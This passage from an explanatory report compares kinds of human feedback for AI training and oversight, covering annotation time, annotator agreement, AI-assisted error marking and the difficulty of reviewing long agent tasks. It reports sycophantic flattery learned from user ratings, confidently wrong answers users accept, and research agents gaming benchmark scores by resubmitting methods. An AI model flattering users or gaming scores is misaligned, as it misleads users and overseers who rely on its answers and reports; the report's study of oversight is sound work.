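Models also had trouble recognizing the corrections. The researchers picked out real conversations in which Gemini fixed the problem only when it had feedback. When a stronger Gemini model compared the revisions made with and without feedback, it preferred the corrected one just 34% of the time and tended to favour changes in style. Developers who rely on such a judge could conclude that user feedback is useless when it has corrected the answer. The study's title overstates the case, though, since the models fixed many errors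 without help. The researchers also had the models revise answers but did not train them, so the study doesn't show that the corrections would last.

Most users never report a problem. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of it. Many of these conversations ended after one message, but even in longer ones half of the failures drew no reaction. When current models answered a sample of the same requests, they failed less than 10% of the time, but most of their failures were still invisible in this sense. In one common pattern, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, and the user accepts it and might well give it a thumbs-up.

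### What becomes possible once a failure can be measured

Flattery is hard to mark in a single answer, but a benchmark can measure it over many. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and built on the ones that scored best. Their score on each benchmark was

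share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents maximized the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks per failure, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score well. For example, a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of 0.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

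In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the released version. Automatic scorers judged the answers in all these experiments, so humans mainly chose and validated the tests.

Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to improve. An unsuspected shortcut or a hidden preference falls into this group until someone names it. Measurement can also mislead. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to judge, research can look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents spot.

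### Does coarse feedback cover these failures best?

Coarse feedback, such as an outcome label or a preference, catches some failures that no one can locate, because an overseer can give it without knowing where the fault is. Judging the whole text exposed more misleading summaries than checking each fact, and testers sensed that GPT-4o was "off" without being able to say why. But coarse feedback misses any failure that doesn't affect the verdict. Gemini's overall scores missed most of the medical omissions, and a model's hidden love of cats affects no verdict until someone asks about animals.

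Even when the verdict is right, the model may learn the wrong remedy. For example, if the dose model respects the order's 250 mg daily limit only in answers that happen to be long, training on outcome labels encourages length as well as attention to the limit. If the fault occurs early in a long answer, the useful part of the signal is also weaker by the time it reaches the outcome. A critique such as "you missed the daily limit" avoids this confusion if the training method preserves its content.

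GPT-4o's flattery shows the same problem at a larger scale. A thumbs-down on a critical review of a business plan could mean that the review was wrong or that the user didn't like hearing it. A model can reduce both kinds of complaint by praising the plan, which is easier to learn than better judgement.

Developers can make coarse feedback safer by choosing cases in which the wrong remedy fails. If some long answers ignore the daily limit and some short ones respect it, the feedback no longer rewards length. A model that has learned to withhold medical advice could overcorrect and give everyone a schedule, so Gringras included six scenarios in which caution is the right response. Chen and colleagues likewise found that improving a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalized. Someone has to anticipate each wrong remedy to include a case that penalizes it.

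## What does each kind of feedback cost, and how far do annotators agree?

Finer feedback often takes little extra time, because an annotator has to read the text before giving any kind of feedback. In the study of stepwise edits, choosing the better of two long answers took 419 seconds, and choosing and also marking passages in both took 455. Disagreement between annotators is a bigger problem than time. Two people who both think something is wrong with a text often mark different parts of it, and the model may learn nothing from a mark in the wrong place.

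### Labels and rationales for film reviews

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked whether annotators should spend their time labelling new examples or marking the evidence in old ones. They timed 178 crowdworkers on 200 short film reviews, with three people per review. Labelling a review as positive or negative took 141 seconds on average. Highlighting the words that supported a label took 110 seconds when the worker already had the label. Doing both took 263 seconds, 12 seconds more than the two tasks separately, so reading the review once instead of twice saved no time, as the reviews were short and took little time to read.

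The researchers then estimated what different amounts of annotation time would achieve. They calculated from the timings that 30 minutes would yield 13 labels, 16 rationales or 7 reviews with both, and that 24 hours would yield 615, 783 or 328. Nobody annotated for the longer periods. The researchers added that much data to 1,000 reviews that already had labels, and used the rationales in an explanation loss.

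Thirty minutes of rationales did about as well on average as 24 hours of labels on restaurant reviews, product reviews and long film reviews, none of which the model had trained on. This 48-fold difference in time doesn't make rationales 48 times as useful, because the first new labels slightly lowered accuracy and it took about 24 hours of labelling to raise it noticeably above the starting point. Joshi and colleagues suggest that their annotators judged reviews differently from the people who had labelled the original data, so a small batch of new labels mainly added inconsistency. The rationales avoided this problem because they left the original labels in place.

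A harder test used *contrast sets*, in which someone has edited each review to change its meaning. The model gets credit only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly.

| Extra annotation time | Labels | Rationales | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 10 minutes | 68.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| 30 minutes | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
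| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

Rationales did best when annotation time was short, while labels, alone or with rationales, did better at 48 hours. The results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 17 points, so only the broad pattern means much. The 48-hour comparison may also understate how well rationales work. According to the paper, annotators could add them only to the first 1,000 reviews, which would take about 31 hours, and the scores for 24 and 48 hours are identical. On artificial sentences that test single skills, such as handling negation, none of the three kinds of annotation gave steadily better results with more time.

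Writing one list of words for the whole task takes much less work than highlighting words in each review. Joshi and colleagues took two existing dictionaries of emotional words and automatically marked those words in every review. With the same training method, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the word lists, 95.5% with rationales for individual reviews, and 89.8% with neither. The word lists also did slightly better on contrast sets, at 83.5% against 81.5%. But they were much less useful on the artificial sentences, where only one of the six models trained with word lists had a lower average failure rate than the model trained without rationales. The researchers suspect that harder cases require knowledge that only marks on individual examples provide.

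Annotators may need to mark only a few reviews if those are well chosen. The team marked only the 5% of reviews in which even the most important words had low scores on the model's attribution map. The model's accuracy on long film reviews was then 96.5%, compared with 92.4% when the 5% was chosen at random. Strangely, marking 15% or 50% usually worked less well than marking 5%, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

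All these figures come from BigBird-Base, a small language model from 2020. A current model can probably already identify the words in a film review that express approval, so there would be less for the same marks to correct. The timings should change less, since they depend on the annotators.

### Scores, error spans and error types in translation

Translation researchers have compared coarse and fine feedback more directly, because they pay people to judge translations every year. In the simplest method, annotators score a whole segment, usually a sentence or paragraph, from 0 to 100. In the most detailed common method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, specialists mark every error and record its severity and type, such as terminology or style. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method in between, in which annotators mark each error as minor or major,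 without naming its type, and then give an overall score.

The team tested their method on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. They didn't time whole scores, which came from an earlier project, so the table compares the other two methods. Its correlations measure how closely scores for the same segments matched, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Measure | Error spans and a score | Typed errors |
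|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment, averaged over annotators | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Correlation between two groups of annotators | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with the same annotators two months later | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Deliberately damaged translation got a lower score | 86% | 78% |
| Annotator marked the damage | 56% | 76% |

Typed errors also need specialists, who earned twice the hourly wage in this study. Each segment therefore cost almost three times as much to annotate with typed errors as with plain spans.

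The agreement figures favour spans, but not as clearly as the table suggests. The second group to label errors by type used a different interface and found about seven times as many errors as the first, which would lower the correlation under any method. Measured by how they rank segments, annotators were more consistent with themselves when they labelled errors by type. But naming the error clearly adds a lot of disagreement. When specialists repeated their work after two months, only 29% of their marks overlapped with their original marks, and only 12% also had the same severity and category.

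Marking errors seems to make the overall score more reliable. Kocmi and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the translation systems with one from a separate, very careful project that had used typed errors. Marking error spans and then giving a score put 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order, as did a new round of typed-error marking. Whole scores alone did clearly worse, though different people gave them, so some of the difference may come from the annotators. Replacing the annotators' scores with ones calculated from the marked spans also made the ranking worse. This is probably because people judge a translation better when they have just looked for its errors and can see them highlighted. A developer who needs only outcome labels might therefore still ask annotators to mark errors first.

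The damaged translations measure how much harder it is to locate a fault than to notice it. The researchers replaced part of a translation with random words and checked whether annotators scored it lower than the original. They did so 86% of the time, but this includes some luck. If an annotator who overlooks the damage still gives the damaged version a lower score half the time, the share q who really noticed it satisfies

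q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.86

which gives q = 0.72. So annotators noticed the damage in roughly 72% of cases and marked it in 56%. Some of them may have seen it and simply lowered the score, since the method allows that. Specialists who had to record every error marked 76% of the damage, so the instructions affect how often people mark a fault as well as their ability to find it.

### Letting an AI system mark the errors first

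Having a machine mark likely errors in advance saved annotators little time in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024). A system based on GPT-4 made the marks, and annotators could delete, change or add marks before giving their score. The time per segment fell from 58 to 52 seconds, with segments averaging 18 words. Most of the time must therefore go into reading, comparing the translation with the original and deciding on a score, though checking the suggested marks takes some time too.

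The paper also reports that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. This overstates the method's efficiency, because the number of marks rose from 0.45 to 1.63 per segment and the AI system supplied most of them. The 71-second figure is also hard to reconcile with the others, since 58 seconds and 0.45 errors per segment would come to about 129 seconds per error.

The AI assistance saved more time by making the scores more consistent than by speeding up each judgement. In the paper's example, about 2,000 judgements with assistance ranked the translation systems as accurately as 2,500 without it. At 52 seconds per judgement with assistance and 58 without, that is 29 hours instead of 40. Annotators also agreed more closely with each other, partly because they started from the same suggestions. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people who accept the same wrong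 suggestion also agree.

There was little sign here that pre-filled marks made annotators careless. Annotators given these marks passed about 75% of the checks in which the AI system had left a damaged translation unmarked, roughly the same as annotators working without help. They also made as many changes to the suggestions at the end of the job as at the beginning.

Annotators can save more time by skipping some segments. When the AI system found no errors in a segment, people added none in 89% of cases. Leaving out such segments would save up to 24% of the budget, and all but one of the comparisons between translation systems would come out the same. This works for ranking systems because a few missed errors hardly change an average. Skipping segments this way would be a bad way to look for a failure that AI systems don't recognize, since it would remove the examples an overseer needs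 to see. For example, if the AI system found no errors in "adults take three doses", nobody would read that answer.

The AI system that suggests errors may also favour translations from related models. A translation system built on GPT-4 came first both in the AI system's ranking and in the ranking from people who had started with the AI system's error marks. Zouhar and colleagues recommend using two different language models to suggest errors.

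### Splitting answers into claims

An interface can also break up the text and leave the judgement to the annotator. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to split two chatbot answers into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The annotator can still read the original texts, and gives an ordinary preference at the end.

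In a test with 160 people, participants chose the answer preferred in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with this interface and 61.6% without it. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer with the interface. The gain in agreement was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among people who weren't always certain of their choices.

An improvement of 4.7 points may sound too small to justify the extra time, but at this level of accuracy it matters a lot. If annotators make independent mistakes and someone takes a majority vote, the number of votes needed for a given reliability is roughly proportional to

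a × (1 − a) / (a − ½)²

where a is the accuracy of one vote. This comes to 17.6 for an accuracy of 61.6% and 8.4 for 66.3%, so the new interface would need fewer than half as many votes. The extra 18 seconds would then be worthwhile whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds. This calculation treats the existing labels as correct, and the study used only ten pairs of answers, so the real saving could be much smaller or larger.

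Judging a text claim by claim works poorly for some faults. Shi and colleagues say that their interface doesn't suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, and one participant warned that people might never read the text as a whole. A story that misleads by telling true events in the wrong order would look fine as a list of claims, especially since the interface lets annotators sort the claims by relevance.

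### When disagreement is information

In the translation study, it makes sense to treat disagreement about a damaged sentence as error. But people can also disagree because they want different things, and then a developer may want to know how opinions are distributed. A graded rating helps here because it records how strongly someone approves or disapproves, though it doesn't locate a fault.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found that developers lose much of this benefit if they simply average the ratings. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers in two ways. One method adjusted the observed distribution towards a typical one, and the other trained a small neural network on earlier questions.

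With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the simple method with 18. With a five-point scale it needed about 10, 44% fewer than the simple method, and with the full 11-point scale it needed 54% fewer. The network can learn what each person's ratings usually mean. A mild complaint from a rater who is harsh about everything, for example, suggests that others will approve. A yes-or-no answer would record mild and furious complaints alike as "no".

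Developers of language models often collect graded preferences but keep only which answer won. Kagrecha and colleagues calculate how many ratings developers could save by using the full grades. Suppose 20 people rate each of 10,000 items on a five-point scale, for 200,000 ratings in total. If a trained network needs only 14 ratings per item, plus another 20 on each of 1,000 items to train it, the total is 160,000, or 20% fewer. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the combined ratings, so they haven't shown that the saving carries over to a language model's behaviour. The method also needs the same people to rate many items, while large annotation projects usually spread the work among many people.

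### A worked budget

The following budget uses invented numbers to show how time and reliability combine. The expected gain from an hour of feedback is

gain per hour = (3600 / t) × p × q × g

where

- t is the number of seconds per judgement, including reading;
- p is the share of examples that contain the failure;
- q is the chance that the annotator marks the failure correctly when it is there;
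- g is the gain from one correct mark, in any fixed unit.

Suppose a flag takes 60 seconds and a span annotation takes 70, since annotators spend most of that time reading. A correct span is worth three times as much as a correct flag because it shows the model which words to change.

| Feedback | t | q | g | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 0.8 | 1 | 48p |
| Span, fault easy to locate | 70 | 0.5 | 3 | 77p |
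| Span, fault hard to locate | 70 | 0.1 | 3 | 15p |

The first span might mark a false reason that the dose model has written out. The second might be a guess at the place of an unlocalized failure. The two kinds of feedback break even when

(3600 / 70) × q × 3 = 48

or q ≈ 0.31. Below that, an annotator should just flag the example.

Time matters less than reliability in this example. With q at 0.5, the span would remain the better choice until it took more than 112 seconds, almost twice as long as the flag. Annotators in the translation study marked the damage about 0.78 times as often as they noticed it (56% against 72%), while the break-even ratio here is 0.31/0.8, or 0.39. Spans would therefore clearly be better for that kind of fault, though it was a string of random words, which is about as easy to locate as a fault can be.

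The value of p has a large effect on the size of the gain, but not on which kind of feedback gives the larger gain, as long as annotators see the same examples. Raising p from 5% to 20% by choosing examples well would quadruple the gain from either kind, whereas switching from flags to spans would multiply it by at most 1.6. Choosing convincing wrong answers had a similar effect for step labels in mathematics.

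The formula leaves out false flags, which become a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of examples contain the failure, and annotators flag 80% of those but also 5% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 examples, they will flag 16 correctly and 49 by mistake. If a false flag does as much harm as a correct one does good, training on these flags makes the model worse. A second annotator who checks only the 65 flagged examples would cost little and could remove most of the false flags.

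The most uncertain number is g, because the studies that timed people didn't measure how much one correct flag or span improves a model, and the value surely changes as training goes on. In the film-review experiment, the first half-hour of rationales helped on new datasets, while about a day of labeling was needed before labels helped much. The formula is therefore better for deciding what to do with the next few hours than for planning a whole project.

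### Reading a day's work

AI agents now complete tasks that would take a person a day or more, so reading through their work takes far longer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

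Exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly depends on how one estimates the human times. But if those estimates were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 24 hours could then mean anything from about 10 to 55 hours, and even 10 hours of work could take a long time to review.

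Suppose an overseer needs an hour to read what an agent did, then 10 seconds to flag it or 60 seconds to mark a span. The totals are 3,610 and 3,660 seconds, so marking a span takes only 1.4% longer. With the same values of q and g as before, the break-even q for spans falls from 0.31 to 0.27. After an hour of reading, it makes little sense to save 50 seconds by not recording where the fault is.

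However, the overseer now makes one judgement an hour instead of about 60. In a 40-hour week, the overseer can review 40 tasks, and if 5% contain the failure, only two will show it. The overseer will probably also be less likely to locate the fault, because the cause may be a small decision the agent made hours before anything visibly went wrong. Searching for it could take much longer than the first reading.

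When a task has a checkable answer, a program can supply the outcome label, so the overseer can read the cases where a correct result might hide bad reasoning. Open-ended work is harder, and AI assistance is less dependable there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also judged the evaluations that models had designed for them and found none of them useful.

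Long tasks also make it expensive to find out whether feedback worked. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Reviewing an agent's work takes less time than doing it, but an overseer who spends an hour on each of 50 tasks before training and another 50 afterwards needs 100 hours to measure the change. With a failure rate of 5%, each set would contain two or three failures, too few to show whether the feedback had cut the rate in half.
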